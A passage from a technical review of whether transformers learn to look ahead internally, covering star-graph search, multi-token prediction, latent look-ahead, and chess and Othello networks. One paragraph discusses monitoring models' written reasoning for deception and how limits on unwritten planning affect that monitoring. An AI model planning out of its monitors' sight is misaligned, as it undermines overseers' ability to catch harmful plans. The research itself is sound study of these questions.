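The small transformer reached a ceiling of three steps, while even smaller networks trained by Saparov and colleagues handled 20. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to graded difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues also found to matter for models that write out their steps. A training set balanced across depths lets a network start with shallow problems and repeat the same operation for deeper ones, whereas training at a single depth gives no credit for partial success.

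Bachmann and Nagarajan give a rough idea of the difficulty. If a model had to choose each step from a fixed set of operations and got no credit until every step was right, training would have to try every combination. With five possible operations per step, for example, there are 125 combinations for three steps, 3,125 for five and 390,625 for eight. Gradient descent doesn't actually try each combination, but this growth in combinations may explain why much larger models gained only a step or two.

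*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. In its task, the model has to apply *k* lookups given in the prompt, interleaved with *k* hidden ones that it must learn from the training data. A fairly shallow transformer can do this, but if every training problem has all *k* rounds, a broad class of learning methods used to model gradient descent needs exponentially many examples or computing steps in *k*. If the data also include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to *k* rounds, gradient descent can learn the task from polynomially many examples, whether the easy problems come first or all the problems are mixed together.

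But the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times more graphs than Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer, generated new ones throughout training, and let every position read the whole input. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of graded difficulty. Frydenlund trained eight-layer, text-generating transformers on 100 million newly generated star graphs. When the graphs were all one size, the models failed even on two branches of four vertices, so fresh data alone was not enough. They learned the task when trained on a mixture of branch lengths.

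Choosing the goal at random from anywhere along the branch also worked, since some goals were then close to the start. Training on certain trees and testing on star graphs worked too. Frydenlund argues that all these changes split the task into smaller versions of itself. In an online *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan likewise expects models to solve the problem if the training data mix graphs of different complexity. But none of Frydenlund's methods worked well on large graphs, which matches what Saparov and colleagues found.

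In one of Frydenlund's failed experiments, the model had to write the first and last vertex of every branch before giving its answer. It learned to list the first vertices in order, but it usually could not name the matching last vertex. Finding that vertex only required following the edges, not choosing between branches. The hard part of the star graph therefore seems to be learning to follow a long chain in one pass, and choosing a branch is easy once the model can do that.

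Reading left to right also causes part of the difficulty. When Frydenlund listed each branch's edges in order, but still mixed with edges from other branches, the models learned the task without any change in the task's difficulty. In a shuffled list, an edge may appear before the one that leads to it, so the model has to learn separate ways of linking the two.

### Changing what the network has to predict

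Researchers can also keep the data and change the training objective. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once, with a separate output layer for each token. At test time, the model used only the output for the next token. On star graphs with two branches of four vertices, accuracy stayed at 50 percent with ordinary training. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100 percent with half a million training graphs.

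The extra prediction rewards the network for using the goal before it writes the first vertex. On the shortest paths, where the goal comes two steps after the start, the second output must be the goal itself. Huang and colleagues prove that the first layer learns from this to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the vertex that leads to it. Xu and colleagues exclude graphs of this depth from their tests because a model can solve them by finding the goal's neighbour, without looking ahead. The proof therefore explains how backward tracing might begin. For longer paths, the evidence comes from experiments in which a larger transformer showed the same attention pattern.

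The benefit extends to problems other than stars. On 3-SAT, the puzzle with true-or-false values, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with ordinary training to 87.5 percent when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, also changed what the network does before it answers. Their method, latent look-ahead, repeatedly feeds the network's final activation back in as if it were another input token, for a set number of steps. They train the first of these hidden steps to predict the next token of the answer, the second to predict the one after it, and so on. The hidden steps can attend to one another in both directions, so the prediction of a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one.

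In a small Sudoku, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row can only hold 3. A model that fills in cells from left to right has to choose a value for the first cell immediately. With latent look-ahead, it can work out the later cell before choosing 1 for the first.

| Task | Ordinary training | Extra blank tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
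| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Choosing which of two vertices is reachable | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the 9×9 result as a rise from 15 to 35 percent, while its results give a rise from 12.5 to 35.5 percent. Either way, accuracy more than doubled, though the model still failed on nearly two thirds of the puzzles. The gain in mazes is about six of the 200 test mazes and could easily be chance.

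Extra computation explains only part of the improvement. On 4×4 Sudoku, an ordinary 32-layer transformer scored 80 percent, while the two-layer network with latent look-ahead scored 89 percent with about the same amount of computation. But the hidden steps spread the work over several passes, so the result does not show that a single pass can plan further. The hidden steps may also work more like a rough draft of the answer than a search through alternatives. When Noci and colleagues plotted the predictions in these steps, some lay between two digits early on and then settled on one, which could reflect either a search or a guess that becomes more confident.

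Latent look-ahead was less successful with small pretrained language models, which on the whole did no better with it on mathematics and logic problems. Multi-token prediction is already used to train large models, including DeepSeek-V3, but the tests on graphs and puzzles don't show how much planning it teaches these models.

### Data that nobody has balanced

Most training data resemble the ordinary graphs more than either the balanced ones or the single-depth stars. They include plenty of easy problems for a model to start with, so the complete failure on star graphs is a poor guide to what it will learn. But deep problems may be rare. Suppose each extra step of look-ahead makes a problem ten times rarer. A billion problems would then include about 900 million that need one step and only 900 that need seven. If every seven-step problem were a choice between two options, guessing at all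 of them would add less than a millionth to the average loss. Training would therefore put almost no pressure on the model to learn to look that far ahead, even though it had easier problems to build on.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found this kind of imbalance in existing data. The "hard" category of one popular graph-reasoning test has graphs of at least 26 vertices, but they calculate that its average look-ahead is at most about 1.8. Most problems in large knowledge graphs and collections of proofs were also shallow, with a long tail of deep ones. One question about asteroids would take 177 steps through a database of facts. The language models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did well at the depths common in such data but failed abruptly on deeper problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models cannot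 generalize beyond the complexity typical of their training data. That fits Saparov's results, but the team could not examine the commercial models' training data. The best-performing models also wrote out their reasoning, so the results do not measure planning in a single pass.

Unbalanced data will therefore most likely produce a model that looks a few steps ahead and relies on heuristics beyond that. A very large dataset could still contain enough deep problems to teach a model to look further ahead, even if they make up a tiny share of it. Web text may or may not contain enough of them.

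Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful plans, which works only if the model has to write its reasoning down. Xu and colleagues conclude that a low ceiling on unwritten planning would make such monitoring more reliable. They consider star graphs a fair test because the graphs offer no shortcuts, so they take a failure there as evidence of a basic limit of learning from answers. Frydenlund thinks the star graph is hard because it is minimal, and warns against treating it as a stand-in for search in natural data. The training experiments support Frydenlund, since small changes to the data removed the failure on small graphs. The ceiling of five steps applies to models that learn from one depth at a time, and a developer could raise it by mixing in easier problems or by training the model to predict further ahead.

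## Distilling a chess engine's judgements into a network

Chess engines give a network more to learn from than star graphs do, because they score every move, good or bad. ChessBench, the dataset that Ruoss and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, contains 15.3 billion of these scores. Networks trained on it play strong chess with almost no search at playing time. They may have learned to search internally, or just to judge positions very well.

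### How the dataset works

Ruoss and colleagues extracted every position from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. They then had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which would have taken 8,864 days on a single machine. Schultz and colleagues report that their builds of Stockfish 16 examine 350,000 to 700,000 positions per second. At that speed, each evaluation is based on a search of roughly 17,500 to 35,000 positions.

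Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of *c* centipawns into a chance of winning with Lichess's formula:

$$\text{win \%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An even position converts to 50 percent, a one-pawn advantage to 59 percent and a three-pawn advantage to 75 percent. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded all these cases as 100 percent.

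They divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained networks to predict the right bin. The training target gives some weight to neighbouring bins, so the loss is smaller for a near miss than for a distant one.

### Three targets and three ways to choose a move

The researchers trained networks to predict three different things. Each one needs its own procedure for turning predictions into a move.

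| Target | Input | How the program chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| Move value | A board and one legal move | Run the network once for each legal move and play the one with the highest expected value |
| Position value | A board | Make each legal move, run the network on the resulting board, and play the move that leaves the opponent worst off |
| Best move | A board | Run the network once and play the most probable legal move |

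The position-value player looks one move ahead, but the program around the network generates the boards and compares the results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this kind of play as emulating a search of depth 1. The move-value player also compares its options outside the network, but the network has to compute how each move changes the board. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each of these players needs about 30 forward passes per move. Only the best-move network chooses a move in a single pass.

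In a test with 9-million-parameter networks, the move-value player solved 83.3 percent of chess puzzles, the position-value player 77.5 percent and the best-move player 65.7 percent. Much of the move-value player's lead came from having about 30 times as many labels. When each network got 40 million training examples, the two value players were equally strong, about 250 Elo points above the best-move player.

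Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move network does worse because its labels contain no information about the other moves. Comparing moves outside the network could also explain part of the gap. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, has a policy network and a value network. It was 215 points stronger when it looked one move ahead with its value network than when it played by its policy network. The difference was 126 points for Leela Chess Zero. These comparisons don't isolate that effect either, because the two networks learn from different targets.

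### How strong the networks are

For their main experiment, the researchers trained three move-value networks on the full dataset. The largest has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. They tested it on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the solution was correct. The network keeps no memory between moves, so it has to work out the continuation again at each move.

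| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9M | Compares moves only | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench, 136M | Compares moves only | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench, 270M | Compares moves only | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | One move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2470 | 95.6% |
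| Leela, policy | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Full search | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network's Lichess ratings, 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots, come from blitz games. The version of Stockfish that labelled the data reached 2713 against bots. In the tournament, where both played in the same pool, the network was rated 412 points below Stockfish, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 0.09 points per game.

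Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The paper calls 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term "grandmaster" for networks of this kind, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. Apart from online blitz, they found only one reported set of games against a person, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Full engines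 are far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a computer chess list in April 2026, though that list's scale differs from both the online and over-the-board scales.

Memorization cannot explain this level of play. The training data contains 14.7 percent of the boards in the test games, mostly from very early in the game, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions. Schultz and colleagues ran the same check on their own larger chess model and found that almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its games appeared in its training data.

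### What the depth test shows

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in small networks that had the same number of parameters and were trained on a million games.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move found in ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Depth clearly helps up to a point, since the networks with 8 or more layers did much better than the shallower ones. The differences above 8 layers are too small to interpret, because with 1,000 puzzles each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one on both measures, so at least one of those runs probably went badly. The researchers made the deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters fixed, and this may have cancelled out some of the benefit of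 depth.

A general improvement with depth is only weak evidence of search. Sorting the puzzles by how many moves a player must foresee would show whether each network fails beyond a predictable number. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a chess network relies on later layers when set to play at a higher level, but this could also reflect better judgement.

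The theoretical results on graph search don't transfer easily to chess. In those constructions, the input lists the whole graph, and the network has a place to store which vertices are reachable from each one. A chess network receives only the current board, in 77 tokens, and must compute any future positions itself. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three half-moves (moves by one side). A network with so few places to store information could follow a handful of promising lines, but it could not do the broad search that Stockfish does.

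### What the mistakes reveal

Ruoss and colleagues recruited chess players of at least National Master level to study the network's games. The players found that a single tactical blunder could explain most of its losses to bots. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3. White pushed a pawn to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's path to it, and the queen took the bishop on the next move. A search four half-moves deep would have revealed the loss. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, a report on a different chess transformer, also notes that networks without search still make tactical errors that an engine with search would avoid.

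Another game provides more direct evidence. The network strongly favoured a rook capture and evaluated the resulting position as better for Black, while Stockfish evaluated it as better for White. On the next move, the network's evaluation switched to match Stockfish's. Looking one move further for each side and applying the same evaluation there would have revealed the problem before the capture. This is only one position, but it is hard to reconcile with the network reliably looking ahead even two half-moves.

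The network also plays aimlessly when it is winning easily. In one position, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. It could then switch to a different plan on the next turn, and it sometimes drew or even lost such games. This apparent failure to plan is largely due to the training labels. They score every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so training never rewarded the network for preferring a quick one. Even a network that had searched all the way to checkmate could not have expressed the difference in its output.

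To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The network therefore had some help from a search engine in finishing games. Schultz and colleagues later removed this need by also training their model to output the engine's preferred move.

The gap to Stockfish does not seem to come from weak labels. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 0.5 seconds per evaluation instead of 0.05, their small network's puzzle score hardly changed, going from 84.0 to 83.3 percent. Stockfish already solves nearly all the puzzles with the shorter limit, so the labels that matter for the puzzles may have been much the same. The longer searches might therefore have made little difference even if the network was learning to search.

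### Unusual boards and different rules

Testing a network on unfamiliar boards is another way to tell search from a learned evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench's best-move labels, leaving out every board with more pieces of one type than a normal game starts with, such as three white queens, and every board where one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. It then tested the network on those boards and on stranger ones.

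| Test boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

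The network had learned the rules in a general form. Its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose the king to check. It made this mistake in just 4 of 342 cases with pinned pieces. To avoid it, a network has to take into account how the board would look after the move, at least around the king.

Move quality is harder to interpret. It barely fell on the unfamiliar puzzles, where usually only one move is good. It fell much further on boards with extra pieces, but a player with three queens or fifteen knights often has many winning moves, and the labels don't distinguish between them. Many moves are also about equally good at the start of a game, so agreement with Stockfish's first choice isn't very informative there either.

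Whole games give a clearer result. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, Stockfish can search just as it does in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues had their network play ordinary chess and Chess960 against five weakened levels of Stockfish. Its average rating against them was about 240 points lower in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two variants were almost the same, 1571 and 1550. The researchers suggest that humans also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled pieces put both sides at a disadvantage.

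The smallest ChessBench network had a similar problem, with a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. The largest network's rating fell less, by about 130 points on average relative to eight levels of Stockfish in tournaments that Schultz and colleagues ran. Their own model, which had also trained on Chess960, lost fewer than 60 points. A general search procedure would not need this extra training, so the improvement suggests that much of the network's skill depends on familiarity with the positions.

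Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Their network came last, behind all five levels of an engine programmed with the variant's rules. This is weak evidence about look-ahead, because the network had no information that the goal had changed, and even perfect internal search would fail if it pursued the wrong goal.

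### Stronger play from a single pass

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) developed a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. Its attention adapts to the geometry of the position, so a rook's square, for example, can easily draw on information from squares along its row and column. They trained the network on games that Leela had played against itself with MCTS. It learned to predict how much of the search went to each move, and who won the game.

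| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| ChessBench, 270M | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The policy version chooses a move in one forward pass. It outplayed the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network, which evaluates every legal move separately, by 75 rating points while using about 1/56 of the computation. That lead is modest given error margins of about 36 points on each rating, but the result shows that a network can play at this level without a separate step outside it to compare moves.

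This strength still comes from search carried out in training, and it does not replace search during play. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela engine, which searches with MCTS, it added more than 100 points compared with an older network of similar size, and the engine beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. A sacrifice that is right for a player who will calculate the follow-up accurately may be wrong for one who won't. A network without search also reaches different positions from those in its training games. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself without search and trained it on the results. After about 2,000 training steps, its puzzle score had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and its score on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent.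 Its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly.

In the puzzles it newly solved, the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. It gained nothing on puzzles where the original network had given the solution less than about a 5 percent chance. This looks more like a better ranking of familiar candidates than a deeper search. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength. In ChessBench, the largest network likewise solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was 171 points weaker.

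### Adding search back

Schultz and colleagues' multi-action-value model (MAV) has ten times as many parameters as the largest ChessBench network and learned from 54.3 billion chess move values. Without search, the two were about equally strong, at 2923 and 2926 on that study's scale. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MAV, which also learned three other games and had to keep track of the board itself. Still, a much larger model trained on more data had not closed the gap to engines that search.

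They then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program runs MCTS, chooses which moves to explore next and combines the results. It calls the model to update the board, list the legal moves and estimate their values. In written search, the model does all of this itself as it writes out its tree of moves.

| MAV with external search | Estimated Elo | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
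| No search | 2923 | not reported |
| 100 rounds | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 rounds | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 2,000 rounds | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The ratings are estimated from Stockfish's results at fast time controls, which would be far too fast for MAV. At full strength, with two seconds per move, Stockfish had a rating of 3474 on the same scale.

The model also played better with written search when it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. Across 5,980 positions checked, 99.6 percent of its trees had the requested shape. The study does not show which method is better for the same amount of computation. It measures external search in model calls and written search in tokens, and the researchers stopped the written-search games once one side had a decisive advantage.

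Adding a search of 2,000 rounds to MAV's quick estimates gained almost 300 points, so the estimates did not already contain everything the search would find. The model could still be looking a few moves ahead internally, since a longer search would improve on that too.

### A distilled algorithm or a learned evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into a transformer. Their evidence supports the claim that the network gives roughly the same answers as Stockfish, but not that it reaches them in a similar way. Their main argument is that the network cannot have memorized the positions, but a network that had only learned to evaluate positions well could also handle new boards. The network cannot be running a literal copy of the algorithm, because one pass through 16 layers cannot examine thousands of positions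 in turn.

A network can evaluate some positions better than a search does. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, using one of their networks, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. Their largest network gave the position a 76 percent chance of a draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated it as winning for the other side. In this case the network's advantage came from having learned to recognize the kind of position.

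Another of their examples could involve look-ahead. The network gave a probability of 37 percent to pushing a pawn to b4, which would trap a white rook. When the researchers removed the white pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible, the probability fell to under 5 percent. The network might have worked through the rook's possible escapes, or it might have learned to recognise a trapped rook. Jenner and colleagues' work on Leela's activations is better suited to distinguishing these explanations than any record of moves.

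A very good learned evaluation, perhaps with some short look-ahead along a few lines, best explains the playing results. The blunders, the drop in Chess960 and the large gains from added search are all evidence against a general search procedure inside the network. Researchers could test this with ChessBench's public model weights by comparing the network's value for a move with its value after the opponent's best reply. If the two often differ sharply when only one reply makes sense, the network is not reliably looking even one reply ahead.

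## Learning from records of games

ChessBench gives a network a value for every legal move, while a game record shows only the move a player chose. Suppose 60 percent of players in some position capture a pawn and lose a rook three moves later. An engine would label the capture a mistake. A network trained on game records minimizes its training loss by giving the capture a probability of 60 percent, even if it has computed internally that the capture loses a rook.

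A network trained on game records learns to predict the moves people played, so training rewards look-ahead only where it improves those predictions. It might often do so, because good players look ahead themselves. Moves also depend on how strong the players are, and researchers often leave players' ratings out of the training text. A network can then predict moves better if it estimates the players' strength from their earlier moves.

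### Othello-GPT

A network that receives only a list of moves has to infer where the pieces are. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this with Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Their eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a sequence of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

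The random-move version's first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version. Memorization cannot explain the low error rate, because when the researchers trained a network on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. The lowest error rate for probes with one hidden layer was 1.7 percent on the random-move network and 9.4 percent on the championship network, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained one.

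Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same random-move network and found, according to the summary in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that it represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so no single direction in the activations means "black". Linear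 probes worked well with "mine" and "yours" as labels, and simple linear edits changed the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout.

Training on random moves doesn't reward planning, because working out how a game might continue doesn't help to predict a random move. The random-move network still learned to track the current board, so an accurate board representation is not evidence of look-ahead.

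Looking ahead could help a network predict moves in the championship games. Li and colleagues mapped how much each square affected the network's chosen move. When the network was trained on random moves, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal, but when it was trained on championship games, many others mattered too. The maps are consistent with the championship network either judging the position as a whole or following lines of play.

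### A language model trained on chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether human games could also teach a network to track the board. Earlier attempts to edit the board in the championship version of Othello-GPT had worked poorly, perhaps because it had so few training games. Karvonen trained networks of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games to predict the text of each game one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo.

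A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a randomly initialized network. Karvonen then subtracted a piece the network was about to move from its internal representation of the board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent.

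Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe of the random network. The network's estimate of skill affects its play. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. In ordinary games, this raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. In games that began with 20 random moves, the score rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The skill probe had attributed 99.4 percent of these random openings to weak players, so the network was probably predicting how weak players would continue. A model trained on game records can therefore play below its ability when the earlier moves look like those of a weak player.

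The probes and edits used by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen target the current board and the players' skill. Neither study tested whether the model represents future moves. To test for look-ahead, researchers would have to probe for the opponent's next reply and edit the model's representation of it in the same way.

Karvonen's results by layer suggest that these networks have few layers available for look-ahead. The 8-layer network represents the board most accurately at layer 6, and the 16-layer network doesn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. That leaves two layers in the smaller network and four in the larger one for following lines of play, though look-ahead could begin earlier in the parts of the board that are already clear. An engine-trained network that receives the board as input can use all its layers to choose a move.

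### How a model can outplay the players it imitates

A model that imitates weak players can play better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, explain this as a kind of majority vote. Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each one blunders in a different position:

| Position | Anna | Boris | Chen | Probability the model learns for the good move |
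|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Good move | Good move | 2/3 |
| 2 | Good move | Blunder | Good move | 2/3 |
| 3 | Good move | Good move | Blunder | 2/3 |

If all *k* players contribute equally to the data, the model learns the average of their move probabilities:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

Here *x* is the position and *y* is the move. A model that samples moves from these probabilities picks the good move two thirds of the time, as often as each player does. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot outperform the best player in the data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results.

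The model can do better if it samples at a lower temperature, which makes likely moves even more likely. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *τ* = 0.5, the odds of the good move rise from 2:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80 percent. At *τ* = 0.1, the odds are 1,024:1, and the model gets all three positions right almost every time, which none of the players ever does.

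The vote fails when most of the players make the same mistake. In a fourth position, the winning move might be a sacrifice whose benefit appears only five moves later. If all three players prefer the same safe move, the model learns to play it too. If Anna finds the sacrifice but Boris and Chen don't, the vote goes two to one against it, and lowering the temperature makes the model play worse than Anna.

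To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move more often, with the share rising from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

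A third model, trained on games between players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the players in this dataset disagreeing less about what to play. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. However, they could measure disagreement only in positions that occur more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame.

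The limit might also come from the network. Karvonen's model, which was the same size and also trained on the text of games, played below the average rating in its training data, about 1690. If networks of this kind cannot play much above 1500, averaging would add little to the third model's play, however varied its data were.

This explanation doesn't require look-ahead. In the three-position example, a table of move counts would do as well as a neural network. In new positions, the network can instead use a learned estimate of which moves are good. Some of the players presumably found their good moves by calculating, and the network can learn the results without repeating the calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and see no evidence in it of solutions beyond those of human experts. A network could also look ahead, but a rating above its teachers'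 is no reason to think it does.

### Maia and other models of human play

Some chess models are supposed to reproduce people's mistakes. The original Maia was a set of convolutional networks, each for one range of ratings, and *Maia-2* (2024) describes the aim as mimicking human behaviour at various skill levels, partly for use in teaching. The second version is a single network that takes the players' ratings as input. *UniMaia* (2026) adds control through written instructions. The third version, Maia-3, uses the Chessformer design of Monroe and colleagues, who tested how often each model predicts the move a person actually played:

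| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Earlier moves or positions as input | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | No | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Maia-3, 79M parameters | 57.1% | Yes | No |

Allie is a transformer that reads the whole list of moves. Adding search improved its predictions of human moves by only 0.2 percentage points, so a model can predict them about as well without search.

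Maia-3 predicts people's moves better when it is also given the previous seven positions, even though the best move almost never depends on them. Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans, and that their earlier moves make later ones easier to predict. A network can recognize a plan already under way and continue it without having worked out the plan itself.

Because Maia-2 and Maia-3 take a rating as input, researchers can also change the level of play without changing the weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed with the rating.

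They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Even layers trained only on activations from the highest rating setting reached 80 percent. The activations therefore contain most of the information needed for the better move even when the network blunders. The gain is narrow, though, because a layer trained for one concept usually made play worse in positions that involved others. All the concepts also describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning to future work.

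### Where Maia-3 finds a knight fork

A knight fork attacks two pieces at once. If they are the king and queen, the opponent has to move the king, and the knight takes the queen. A network could find the fork by following those moves, or just by detecting that both pieces are a knight's jump from the landing square.

In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman (2026) looked for where the smallest Maia-3 network settles on a fork. Litman converted the activations at each stage into move scores, as if the network had ended there. In 92 percent of cases, the fork's score first passed a set threshold after the attention step in the sixth of eight layers. The second-best move crossed the threshold at that point in only 18 percent of cases. When Litman removed one attention head in this layer, the network no longer preferred the fork in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer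 had this effect in at most 11 positions.

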